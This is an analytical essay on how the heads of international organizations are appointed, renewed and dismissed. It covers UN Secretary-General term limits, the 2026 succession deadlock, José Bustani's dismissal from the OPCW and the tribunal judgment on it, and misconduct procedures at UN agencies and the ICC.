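The United States, outvoted fourteen to one in November, could hardly have won a vote to dismiss the Secretary-General a year earlier. A veto only stops the Council from acting. It can therefore protect an incumbent from dismissal in mid-term, but it can also end the tenure at renewal, because the Secretary-General leaves when the term expires unless the Council acts.

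The Assembly could have tried to extend Boutros-Ghali's term, as it had extended Lie's in 1950. The Charter had not changed, and the legal arguments for an extension were no weaker. But the politics were different, because the United States, which had organized the majority against a Soviet veto in 1950, cast the veto itself in 1996. It was the UN's largest contributor, and few governments wanted to fight it on behalf of a man who would then have had to work with it.

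China had also used its veto in 1981, repeatedly blocking Kurt Waldheim of Austria from an unprecedented third term because it wanted a Secretary-General from a developing country. The United States, meanwhile, vetoed Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. After sixteen rounds over six weeks, the Council settled on Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru, as The Global Observatory recounts. The Council has since held informal straw polls on candidates before voting formally.

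The threat of a veto probably has more influence than the record of vetoes suggests, since a Secretary-General who changes course to keep a permanent member's support never faces one. But the threat does not always work. In May 1996, with his renewal months away, Boutros-Ghali published a report that cast doubt on Israel's explanation for shelling a UN compound at Qana in Lebanon, although the United States had pressed him not to.

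### The case for a single seven-year term

One way to remove this pressure is to make the term non-renewable. In 1990, Brian Urquhart, who served under five Secretaries-General, and Erskine Childers, another former senior UN official, proposed a single seven-year term. They argued that it would let a Secretary-General make far-reaching plans "free from undesirable pressures" and give states time for a more orderly search for a successor. Pérez de Cuéllar, who had served two terms, also came to favour a single seven-year term, to make his successors less vulnerable to pressure from member states. Donaldson, who quotes all three, adds that renewal is a particular danger to independence because it needs the support of all five permanent members.

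Limiting the Secretary-General to a single term would not require amending the Charter. In early 1996 the Assembly came close to agreeing on a single term, possibly of seven years, but the dispute over Boutros-Ghali overshadowed the talks. In 1997 it decided to consider the idea before the next appointment, but it had not done so when it appointed Ban Ki-moon in 2006. According to Donaldson, most states want a debate. The five permanent members and a handful of others publicly oppose the reform, and the five have reportedly used their influence to prevent one.

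The main objection to a single seven-year term is that governments would lose their only scheduled chance to judge a Secretary-General's work and act on that judgment, which now comes at the end of the first term. They would have to keep a bad Secretary-General two years longer than they do now, and would lose a good one three years earlier than under the usual two five-year terms.

This reply has some force, but reappointment is a poor check. In 1996 fourteen of the Council's fifteen members wanted to keep Boutros-Ghali, but a single veto blocked his second term. States can also use the check only once, and they had already reappointed Annan when the oil-for-food scandal broke. Under the present system, a Secretary-General who serves ten years needs the consent of the five permanent members to be reappointed after the first five, and faces no further vote after that.

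A single term would remove only part of the pressure on a UN Secretary-General. Candidates would still need all five permanent members to get the job, and could make promises to win them over. Once in office, they would still need money and cooperation from the same governments. The Soviet Union boycotted Trygve Lie after his term was extended, when he had no further reappointment to seek from it.

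The two sides might agree to a trade in which states give up the power to refuse a second term and gain a procedure for removing a Secretary-General who commits serious misconduct. The Rome Statute has a similar arrangement for the ICC Prosecutor. Governments would then have to state a reason for ending a tenure and persuade others that it was true. The permanent members would lose the most, because today each can end a tenure alone and without explanation.

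The permanent members of the Security Council could also obstruct a change to a seven-year term. The Council did not mention a term when it recommended Trygve Lie in 1946, but when it recommended António Guterres in 2021, it specified a second term from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2026. Even if the General Assembly adopted a seven-year term, a permanent member could insist that the Council recommend a candidate for five years.

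### When nobody holds the office

Refusing a head a second term works smoothly only when a successor is ready. None was when Hammarskjöld died in 1961, and the UN had no secretary-general for nearly seven weeks, until it appointed U Thant.

A few of Hammarskjöld's close colleagues, including Andrew Cordier, Ralph Bunche and Urquhart, ran the Secretariat, though nobody had formally given them the Secretary-General's powers. Other senior officials kept authority over their own departments. Cordier, an American who had been Hammarskjöld's executive assistant, acted as informal caretaker, and the Soviet Union objected. It had reason to distrust him because in September 1960, while temporarily in charge of the UN operation in the Congo, he had closed the country's airports and the radio station in the capital. This hurt Lumumba, whom Moscow supported. Cordier resigned in 1962 amid Soviet allegations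 that he had tried to run the UN single-handedly.

The arrangement was enough for routine business but not for the Congo. The Global Observatory points out that Cordier could not change the size of the UN force there, its strategy or its rules on the use of force. Only the Council or the Assembly could make those decisions, and the Council's members were deeply divided over the Congo. So the largest UN operation of the time had to continue under the instructions Hammarskjöld had given before his death.

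IANS traces Thant's title of "acting" Secretary-General to France, which reportedly disliked his sympathy for Algerian independence and accepted him on that condition. He was appointed only for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term, after which any permanent member could veto his reappointment. In November 1962, after a year in office in which he had won praise for his part in the Cuban missile crisis, the Assembly appointed him full Secretary-General until November 1966, a term of five years counting his time as acting Secretary-General.

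The UN has had a Deputy Secretary-General since 1998. The Assembly created the post by resolution 52/12 B, at Annan's suggestion. The resolution authorizes the deputy to act for the Secretary-General at headquarters "in the absence of the Secretary-General", and in other cases that the Secretary-General decides. It bars the deputy's term from exceeding the Secretary-General's, but does not mention a vacancy in the Secretary-General's office.

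Donaldson thinks the resolution is enough to cover a death or resignation in mid-term. Under the Secretariat's own rules, an official who fills in for a vacant post automatically receives its authority. On his reading, the deputy could exercise all the Secretary-General's powers until states chose a successor, without a Council vote. This would have spared the UN weeks of improvisation in 1961. But the deputy's authority is delegated by the Secretary-General, and it is not obvious that the delegation remains valid after the Secretary-General dies or resigns. The Global Observatory similarly argues that every task the resolution gives the deputy assumes there is a Secretary-General to assist or represent.

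The deputy's position is much weaker when a term simply runs out. Donaldson accepts that the deputy could serve only until the Secretary-General's term was due to end. The Global Observatory suggests that the resolution's vague wording might allow a deputy to take over temporarily even then. But the limit on the deputy's term is one of the resolution's few clear provisions, and it weighs against that reading.

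### The 2026 deadlock

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, and by 5 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. No Secretary-General's term has ever expired without a replacement, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

In the straw polls, each of the fifteen members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In some rounds the permanent members use red ballots, so that everyone can see how many potential vetoes a candidate faces, though not whose they are. The Council does not publish the results, but they leak within hours. It needed six rounds to choose Guterres in 2016. The tenth round of 2026, on 30 November, left all eight candidates facing opposition from at least one permanent member. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the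 figures for four of them:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had the nine votes needed for a recommendation, but two permanent members opposed her and would have to support her or abstain. Nusseibeh was one vote short, but only one permanent member opposed her, down from three ten days earlier. She also faced criticism over accusations that her country, the United Arab Emirates, had backed a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war. The Emirates deny this.

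The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said after the tenth round that the Council might have to consider "some type of caretaker" if it could not agree. Guterres said in an interview that he would not stay on after December, according to Geo News' *UN chief says US-Iran peace deal possible* (2026). A Russian foreign ministry official had said in November that the options included temporarily extending Guterres's term or appointing another official. Some diplomats speculated that one of the under-secretaries-general, who run the UN's departments, might take charge.

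The UN has not said what would follow. Its spokesperson declined to comment in November, and ABC News reported on 4 December that the organization had given no indication. The precedents suggest four possibilities, and none would be easy.

| Arrangement from 1 January 2027 | Who would have to agree | Nearest precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend Guterres's term | Council and Assembly | None by this route | He has refused |
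| Appoint an acting Secretary-General | Council and Assembly | U Thant, 1961 | The permanent members must agree on a name |
| Extend or appoint by the Assembly alone | Assembly majority | Lie, 1950, an extension only | Doubtful legality, and states might refuse recognition |
| Let the deputy or another official take charge informally | Nobody formally | Cordier, 1961 | No legal basis for decisions reserved to the Secretary-General |

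For the third arrangement, The Global Observatory proposes relying on "Uniting for Peace", the November 1950 resolution in which the Assembly claimed the power to act on threats to peace despite a veto. It argues that a leaderless UN could be such a threat. This seems to stretch the resolution, which concerns recommendations to states about matters such as invasions. The International Court of Justice's 1950 opinion on admitting members also counts against an appointment by the Assembly alone. The Assembly had extended Lie's term without the resolution, which it adopted two days later.

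An informal caretaker could keep the buildings open and the salaries paid. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, compared the situation to a supertanker whose captain has died. In his comparison, the first officer can do many things but can't make senior appointments or settle the budget. Only the Secretary-General can submit the core budget to the Assembly or formally bring a threat to peace before the Council under Article 99. A vacancy would also come during a large reorganization of the UN and steep cuts in American funding.

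A rule that the incumbent stays until a successor takes office would reverse the effect of the veto at the end of a term. A permanent member could keep an incumbent it liked in office for as long as it blocked every other candidate. The United States threatened to do much the same for Lie in 1950. An interim head other than the incumbent, with full powers and a fixed end date, would avoid this. The Global Observatory recommends that the Assembly adopt procedures for interim appointees with full powers and a set time limit, though the five permanent members would still have an interest in who was appointed.

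The approaching deadline presses the permanent members to compromise, because they would take most of the blame for a vacancy. In 1971 the Council approved Waldheim with only ten days to spare. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, had been fairly confident of a deal before Christmas, but by 4 December he thought a vacancy was becoming more plausible by the day. The next day, in Qatar, Guterres called the Council "paralysed" and blamed the deadlock on divisions among the great powers, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). He added that his successor must be independent of powerful nations. The Council was still voting on the same eight candidates.

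## José Bustani: dismissed by member states without a dismissal rule

In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, by majority vote, although their treaty had no rule for dismissing one. Russia and China voted against, but no state has a veto in the OPCW, so its head cannot rely on one friendly great power as a UN Secretary-General can. An administrative tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then Bustani had been replaced.

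The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Its inspectors watch states destroy their chemical weapons and visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making more. In 2002 the OPCW had 145 member states. All of them sit in the Conference of the States Parties, and 41 sit on the governing board, the Executive Council. The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for four years, renewable once.

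Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the Conference reappointed him by acclamation until 12 May 2005. The OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), dated 17 April, reprints letters in which he reminded governments that the early renewal had been an American initiative. He also quoted Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, who in February 2001 had called the organization's accomplishments "very impressive".

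### From a private request to an open vote

In January 2002, the United States first tried to remove Bustani by asking Brazil, his home country, to recall him. Brazil replied that it had no say in his future. Celso Lafer, then Brazil's foreign minister, later said Powell had told him privately that people in the administration did not want Bustani to stay (*To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, Star-Advertiser, 2013).

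On 18 February an American diplomat told two of Bustani's aides that he should leave within 30 days to avoid damage to his reputation. John Bolton, the under-secretary of state in charge of the campaign, went to The Hague and offered him what Bolton later called "a gracious and dignified exit". Bustani refused. He wrote to Powell that all the members had elected him, so he could not "merely slip away at the request of one or even a few".

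In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, asking Bustani to resign by the end of the month. Even if the motion had passed, it could not have dismissed him. It won 17 votes but needed 28, because the Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members. A State Department spokesman said the vote nevertheless showed that Bustani could no longer lead effectively.

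The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, which required the support of a third of the members. The session opened on 21 April with 113 states present. A motion in the Conference needed two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, traces the two majority rules to separate paragraphs of the Convention. An abstention had the same effect as a vote against in the Council but was not counted in the Conference.

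The difference confused even Bustani's office. On 9 April his special assistant told reporters that a dismissal would need two-thirds of the whole membership, or 97 votes. Bustani had explained the rule correctly to foreign ministers a week earlier and asked any government that opposed his dismissal to vote against it instead of abstaining.

| | Executive Council, March 2002 | Conference, 22 April 2002 |
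|---|---|---|
| Effect of the motion | Asks him to resign | Ends his appointment at once |
| In favour | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Absent | 1 | 2 |
| Votes needed | 28 (two-thirds of all 41 members) | 37 (two-thirds of the 55 votes cast) |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

The 48 votes in favour came from a third of the member states but made up 87 per cent of the votes cast. Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against the motion.

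The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists how each state voted in the Conference's roll call. Every member of the European Union except France supported the dismissal, along with the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and India. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia opposed it. France abstained, as did most African states and all Arab states on the roll. No Latin American state voted in favour.

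Thirteen more delegations attended but do not appear in the roll call, including Moldova, which had co-sponsored the motion. Some delegations had lost their voting rights because they were far behind on their dues. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), several states reportedly paid their arrears in the last days or hours before the vote to take part. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had agreed to pay some states' arrears, which the State Department denied.

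The motion's legal basis was thin. Its text, in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) of 19 April, relied on the Conference's power to consider "any questions, matters or issues within the scope of the Convention". It gave only one reason for the dismissal, a "lack of confidence" in the Director-General. The organization's Legal Adviser had already told the Council in March that the Convention did not allow members to end a term early. The adviser's opinion, circulated in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) of 21 April, was that members had had their chance to replace Bustani in 2000, when his term came up for renewal. The adviser worked for Bustani, so the opinion was not independent, but the motion's sponsors cited no clause that contradicted it. Their best argument was probably the one available at the UN, that the power to appoint implies a power to dismiss.

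### The charges of mismanagement

Washington's public case was that Bustani ran the organization badly. An American paper of early March listed some thirty complaints. On the first day of the special session, Donald Mahley (2002, *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*), the American representative to the OPCW, accused him of overspending in 2000, giving the Council unreliable financial information, making arbitrary personnel decisions and destroying staff morale. Mahley said he did not intend to detail particular instances, and some delegates reportedly booed him. A US official told Brugger (2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*) that the final straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee.

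The organization did have financial trouble. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found a deficit of more than $2.8 million in 2000 and a potential deficit of more than $5.2 million in 2002. The secretariat completed only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001. The external auditor had been recommending changes to budgeting since 1998, but the organization had not fully made them.

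It is harder to say how much of this was Bustani's fault. The budgets counted as income nearly $1 million that 30 member states owed but had not paid. Bustani attributed the 2000 deficit to one country's delay in destroying its weapons, which prevented the OPCW from carrying out inspections there and charging for them. He said the Conference had accepted this explanation in May 2001. The financial rules also barred him from spending money he had not received, and he put American arrears at €1.6 million. He pointed out that Americans nominated by Washington had run finance and administration from the start. His claim that auditors had found no evidence of mismanagement was too generous, given the recommendations that the organization had not carried out, but the auditors do not seem to have found any dishonesty.

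Mahley's most damaging charge was that the United States had received a private document on 5 April in which Bustani offered to replace his deputy with an American of Washington's choosing if this would make the special session unnecessary. If genuine, the document would have badly undercut Bustani's defence of his independence. Bustani called the charge slanderous and, in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002) of 22 April, denied that he or his personal staff had known of any such document. The Conference voted the same day, with the dispute unresolved.

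Bustani had offered to let any independent body investigate him, perhaps with help from the UN Secretary-General. The United States would not accept the offer, so governments had to choose between two untested accounts.

Outside experts were divided. Trevor Findlay, who directed VERTIC, a London organization that studies how states check compliance with treaties, called the American effort "ham fisted", but he also thought the OPCW's management and transparency needed much improvement and that Bustani's struggle to stay had damaged the organization further. Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian group that monitored disarmament treaties, told delegates that none of the thirty complaints amounted to legal grounds for dismissal. He would have accepted as grounds corruption, defiance of the Conference's or the Council's directions, or actions beyond the Director-General's legal powers. This seems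 a fair test, and most of the American complaints concerned ordinary management.

### Iraq

Bustani believed his real offence was his independence, especially over Iraq. By his account, Iraq and Libya had indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the Convention. Joining would have required Iraq to declare any chemical weapons and admit inspectors. The Bush administration was claiming that Iraq had such weapons, but Bustani said his experts had told him none were left. Inspections would therefore have weakened the case for an invasion. He told the Conference he had only followed its instructions to seek universal membership.

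The best evidence for this explanation comes from Bolton's former deputy, Avis Bohlen. She told the Associated Press, in an investigation published in the Sun Journal in 2005, that Bustani's Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". In its March 2002 paper, the United States had complained that Bustani was seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq. Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the special session, said many people believed the United States did not want outsiders meddling in Iraq, and added that they could be right.

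But Bohlen also said that the idea of removing Bustani had not started with Bolton. Ralph Earle, an American arms negotiator, said that he and others in Bolton's bureau had grown unhappy with what they considered Bustani's mismanagement and his habit of acting alone.

Bolton insisted that Bustani was removed for incompetence. In 2013 he said Bustani had made the Iraq argument only "after we invaded", but a State Department official had already dismissed the same argument as "silly" on 29 March 2002, almost a year before the March 2003 invasion.

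Another possible motive was Bustani's insistence on inspecting American chemical plants on the same terms as other countries' plants. He said Bolton had telephoned him in June 2001 and, in a "menacing tone", tried to interfere in his decisions. He also accused Bolton of wanting some American inspection results overlooked. Bolton declined to comment to the Associated Press.

Hart, Kuhlau and Simon (2003), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, thought it unclear whether any specific action had set off the campaign against Bustani, or why it came when it did. Judging from Bohlen's later account, the likeliest explanation is that American officials already found Bustani difficult to deal with, partly for good reasons, and that Bolton acted because of Iraq. The other 47 governments had their own reasons for voting as they did.

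### The threat to withhold dues

One of those reasons was probably money. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened not to pay the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Hart and colleagues write that it seemed willing to withhold its contribution and suspend its participation in the Convention. Diplomats quoted by the Star-Advertiser said Washington warned that Japan and several other countries would stop paying too. The United States and Japan together covered almost half the budget.

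Each member has one vote in the Conference, so the largest contributor has no more formal power than the smallest. The threat to withhold American money worked because a government that saw no grounds for dismissing Bustani might still vote against him so that the inspectors could go on working. The threat was also easy to make, because the United States could have withheld its money and still taken part in the decision. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years' contributions.

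In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (21 April 2002), Bustani argued that members could afford to refuse. The United States had already paid half of its €12 million contribution for 2002, and he asked whether the remaining €6 million was too high a price for keeping the organization independent. But that sum covered only one year, and a lasting American withdrawal would have cost much more. It would also have taken one of the four declared possessors of chemical weapons out of the inspection system.

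No government is on record as saying that money was the reason for its vote. Two days after the vote, a British minister told Parliament that the overriding need was to keep the Convention viable and effective in the long term (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 April 2002 vol 384 c294W*, 2002). He said Bustani had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members and should be replaced by someone all the members trusted. On this reasoning, states can justify a dismissal by withdrawing their confidence, even if the head has done nothing wrong.

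A US official indicated after the vote that Washington would speed up payment of its arrears, and the United States later made a voluntary contribution of $2 million to the 2003 budget. Bustani had warned delegates not to expect large sums after he left. He thought the organization needed a budget increase of more than 20 per cent for 2003 and predicted that the main contributors would allow no more than 10 per cent. In October the Conference approved an increase of about 9.9 per cent.

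The OPCW had no permanent head for three months. Gee, the deputy whom Bustani had reportedly tried to remove, ran it until 25 July, when the Conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina by acclamation for a full four-year term.

### Judgment 2232

Six days before Pfirter's appointment, Bustani had filed a complaint with the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The OPCW had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction over its staff disputes in July 1997, in a letter from Bustani as Director-General. Three judges ruled on his complaint in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered on 16 July 2003. They first had to decide whether they could hear the case.

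The OPCW objected that Bustani was not a staff member, because its regulations place staff under the Director-General's authority and he could hardly be his own subordinate. The judges concluded that he was an international civil servant like the rest of the staff. They called him the organization's "foremost" official and noted that the Conference had set his pay and benefits under the staff regulations, and that the Convention bars the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff from taking instructions from governments.

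The OPCW also argued that its head could go to the tribunal only if explicitly given that right. It pointed to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which decided in 1999 to write such a right into its Director-General's contract. The judges thought UNESCO had been prudent, but would not infer that heads without such a clause had no right to sue.

The most important objection was that the dismissal was a political decision by the organization's highest body. In an earlier case, the tribunal had refused to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's conference of member states. The judges held that this earlier ruling did not apply to a decision about one person's job. They said that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, "even if it is based on political considerations", and that it made no difference that the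 Conference had taken it.

Staff normally had to go through an internal Appeals Council before taking a case to the judges. Bustani would have had to appeal a decision of the Conference to a body set up under his own authority, then wait for his successor to rule. The judges found this absurd and let him come to them directly.

On the merits, the judges ruled against Bustani on some points, finding that the special session had been properly called and that the Conference had broad powers over the secretariat. But they called the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". The dismissal decision mentioned only a lack of confidence, although American officials had made specific accusations in speeches and papers, and many delegates may have agreed with them.

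The judges then described the independence of international officials as essential for the organizations as well as for the officials. A fixed term helps protect a head's independence. They reasoned that if the body that appoints a head could end the term in its "unfettered discretion", officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They did not rule out an early dismissal for grave misconduct, but because it would be a punishment, the head would first need a real chance to defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had replied to the American charges in writing and from the podium, but only to the governments that were about to vote on them.

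The tribunal set aside the Conference's decision. It awarded Bustani his salary and allowances, except the representation allowance, up to 12 May 2005, minus what the OPCW had paid him on his departure. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he meant to give to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries. He said he would donate the €50,000 too.

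These grounds were enough to decide the case, so the judges did not examine Bustani's other arguments, including his claim that the Conference had misused its authority by giving in to American threats over money. They noted that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, but did not rule on whether a member may lawfully use its dues to force out an organization's head, or on whether Iraq was the motive.

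Bustani never returned to the post. He had not asked for reinstatement, and Pfirter had been in office for almost a year. By 2005 Bustani was Brazil's ambassador in London.

### Employee or political officeholder?

International lawyers disagree about what the tribunal did. Some think its judgment, though written as employment law, set a constitutional limit on member states. They argue that the Conference exists only because of the Convention and must respect its guarantees of independence, even when two-thirds of the votes go the other way. In their view, the judges enforced those guarantees by treating the dismissal as a personnel matter, without saying that they were reviewing a political act.

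*Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, raises the main difficulty with this approach. The head of an international organization is an employee, but also holds an office that is part of the organization's constitutional structure. The judges treated Bustani as an ordinary employee as far as possible and only occasionally considered his wider role. That would be adequate for a translator or an accountant, but a Director-General proposes budgets, negotiates with governments and needs their cooperation every day, so losing the governments' confidence is a practical problem even when it is unfair.

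The tribunal's reasoning is also somewhat uneven. To establish jurisdiction, the judges stressed how much the Director-General resembled other staff, but they explained the seriousness of his dismissal partly by what is special about heads, whose fixed terms protect them from the states that appoint them.

The day after the vote, the United States had given its own view of the office. *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (Mahley, 2002) compared the Conference to a company's shareholders, the Council to its board of directors and the Director-General to a chief executive who "serves at their pleasure". The comparison gives the American case limited support, because a company that dismisses its chief executive in the middle of a fixed contract usually has to pay for the remaining time, and the tribunal ordered the OPCW to do much the same. The Director-General also has to inspect the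 member states, whereas a chief executive does not normally inspect shareholders, so states had reason to forbid the Director-General to take instructions from any one of them.

A more serious objection to a staff court reviewing such a vote is that when the OPCW accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction over staff disputes, its members may never have imagined that three judges in Geneva would overrule their plenary body. The tribunal had said in earlier cases that it had only the powers conferred on it. But without the tribunal, no court would have heard the case, since the OPCW has immunity from national courts. The OPCW suggested negotiation, mediation or arbitration, all of which would have needed its own consent or cooperation.

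A head's political role and employment contract can be separated to some extent. Members could have the power to remove a head they no longer want to work with, and still owe damages when they break the contract. Bustani's case ended close to this, but only because he did not ask for his job back. In principle, the judges went further by annulling the decision itself and saying that an appointing body may not dismiss a head at will. Had Bustani sought reinstatement, they would have had to choose between unseating Pfirter, whom the members had appointed by acclamation, and admitting that an unlawful dismissal could stand.

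### What protection a later head has

A head dismissed for vague reasons during a fixed term can now cite Judgment 2232 to claim compensation, at least in an organization that has accepted the ILO tribunal's jurisdiction. The claim does not keep the head in office. The Conference removed Bustani with immediate effect on 22 April 2002, and the tribunal ruled almost fifteen months later.

The compensation is also too small to deter a determined group of states. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) set Pfirter's net base salary at up to about $143,000 a year. If Bustani's pay was similar, the three years left in his term were worth a little over $430,000 before allowances and deductions. The American contribution for 2002 alone was €12 million. The organization pays the damages from its own funds, so the states that opposed a dismissal share the cost with those that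 demanded it.

The ruling may help a head more in the private talks before a vote. A head who expects to recover the rest of the salary in court has less financial reason to resign quickly and can insist on hearing the charges. States that want to avoid a lawsuit have to offer more or produce evidence.

An organization's members could also limit the ruling's effect by adding an express clause that allows them to end the appointment. Neither the treaty nor the contract in Bustani's case had one. Such a clause would weaken a later claim, although the judges' remarks about discretion suggest that they might not accept a clause that required no reasons. Pfirter's terms of appointment, which the Conference approved a year before the judgment, let him resign on six months' notice but gave the organization no right to end his appointment. A head negotiating a contract could ask for an explicit right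 to go to the tribunal, which UNESCO's head has.

The ruling protects heads accused of grave misconduct least, because the judges did not rule out dismissal on that ground. Member states would have to name the misconduct and let an independent body hear the head's defence before they voted. They did neither before dismissing Bustani, but the states that dismissed the ICC Prosecutor in 2026 acted on specific allegations of sexual misconduct.

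## Misconduct procedures and the dismissal of the ICC Prosecutor in 2026

The Bustani ruling requires an independent body to hear the case of a head accused of grave misconduct, but many organizations lacked one. Their investigators usually report to the head, so an investigator who receives a complaint against the head must either investigate a superior or pass the complaint to someone else. Few organizations had a rule on who that should be.

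### A recommendation with a deadline

The UN system's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) had pointed out this gap in 2009. In 2018 it asked governing bodies to create, by 2020, channels for reporting and investigating allegations against heads. It repeated the request in Recommendation 7 of a 2020 report, which called on every organization without a formal procedure for such complaints to adopt one by the end of 2021. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Update on the status of recommendations presented in the JIU Report* (2022) quotes both requests.

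The UN organizations replied in January 2021 through their Chief Executives Board, on which their heads sit. They noted that the recommendation was addressed to the member states and that the deadline was tight, and said they would seek a common approach. By September 2022, nine months after the deadline, FAO reported no developments in the Board or at the UN, though several agencies had begun work on their own. The heads had little reason to hurry. The member states could have acted without them but mostly had not.

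### Where the agencies stood in 2025

FAO's *Information Note* (September 2025) compares twelve specialized agencies. In at least six, a complaint about the head goes first to an office that reports to the head. The table lists seven of the twelve, including the aviation agency ICAO, the intellectual property agency WIPO, the industrial development agency UNIDO and the shipping agency IMO.

| Agency | Who first receives the complaint | Who decides whether to investigate | Who investigates | Who takes the final decision |
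|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Its own oversight office | Executive Board | Outside investigator | World Health Assembly |
| ICAO | UN oversight office | UN oversight office | UN oversight office | Council |
| WIPO | Its own oversight division | Chairs of two member-state bodies | Its own division or an outside investigator | Assembly |
| UNIDO | Its own oversight office | Director of that office | That office or an outside investigator | Industrial Development Board |
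| UNESCO | Its own oversight office | Oversight Advisory Committee | UN oversight office | Not stated |
| IMO | Its own oversight office | Not stated | Its own office or an outside investigator | Council |
| ILO | Chair of the Governing Body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted one of the more detailed procedures in 2025. A complaint against the Director-General goes to WHO's oversight office, which must immediately inform a committee of five outside experts appointed by the Executive Board. The office's director makes an initial assessment. If the complaint warrants investigation, the director notifies the Executive Board's officers and the committee's chair, and sends the file to an outside investigator drawn from a pool.

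The outside investigator carries out a preliminary review, which the expert committee assesses. The 34-member Executive Board then decides, on the officers' recommendation, whether to open a full investigation by an outside investigator. The officers can impose interim measures. When the investigation ends, the officers either close the case or refer it for a decision by the World Health Assembly.

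The procedure is weakest at the start, because the director who makes the first assessment reports to the Director-General. That director can close a case but has to tell the expert committee, so a complaint cannot be dropped without someone outside the secretariat knowing. The procedure also takes time, since a case passes through several bodies before it reaches an Assembly that normally meets once a year.

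ICAO avoids the problem because it has no investigators of its own. Under an agreement signed in January 2022, the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) receives complaints against ICAO's Secretary General, decides whether to investigate and carries out any investigation. OIOS then either closes the case or refers it to the president of ICAO's Council, whose 36 member states decide it, so nobody who works for the accused handles the case. But the procedure does not mention interim measures, so it is unclear whether anyone could suspend a Secretary General during an inquiry. The UN could not copy this solution, because OIOS works under the authority of the UN Secretary-General.

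The ILO had the largest gap. Its rules named the person who should receive a complaint but set out no further steps, though it was drafting a procedure. The IMO had staff regulations on who investigates and who decides, but no specific procedure linking the investigation to the decision. UNESCO's procedure ended with the chair of its Executive Board receiving the report for "further action as appropriate". At UNIDO, one official who reports to the Director General could close a complaint about the Director General without consulting anyone else. FAO was on the third version of its draft procedure almost four years after the inspectors' deadline.

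### Francis Gurry at WIPO

A procedure for investigating a head does not ensure that member states will act on the result. In April 2014 James Pooley, a deputy to WIPO's Director General, Francis Gurry, alleged that Gurry had been behind the secret collection of DNA from staff members' belongings in 2008, during a search for the writer of anonymous letters about Gurry. Pooley also alleged that Gurry had steered a contract to a company run by an acquaintance. Gurry denied wrongdoing, and in May the member states confirmed him for a second six-year term.

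OIOS investigated and reported to the chair of WIPO's General Assembly in February 2016. It found no evidence that Gurry had been involved in taking the samples, although there were strong indications that he had an interest in the results. It also concluded that he had influenced the contract process in the company's favour and that this was inconsistent with the standards expected of WIPO's staff. The member states received only a redacted version of the report and took no disciplinary action. Gurry served until his term ended in September 2020.

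The investigators worked outside WIPO and made an adverse finding, so WIPO's head did not keep his post by controlling the inquiry. Governments may reasonably have thought that one contract did not justify removing him, but nothing obliged them to respond to the report, so they never had to vote on that question or give reasons. At the ICC, by contrast, an outside investigation of the Prosecutor led to a vote of all the member states.

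### Article 46 of the Rome Statute

Karim Khan, a British barrister, headed the Court's prosecution office, not the whole Court. The judges elect one of their own as President, and a Registrar runs the administration. The Prosecutor decides which situations to investigate and whom to charge, subject to the judges' approval at certain stages. In *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform*, Schabas (2026) considers this power greater than that of any other individual in an international organization.

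Article 46 of the Rome Statute sets the same grounds for removing a judge, the Prosecutor or a Deputy Prosecutor, but the required majority and the preliminary steps depend on the office.

| Official | Who must first recommend removal | Votes needed among 125 states |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Two-thirds of the other judges | 84 (two-thirds) |
| Prosecutor | Nobody | 63 (absolute majority) |
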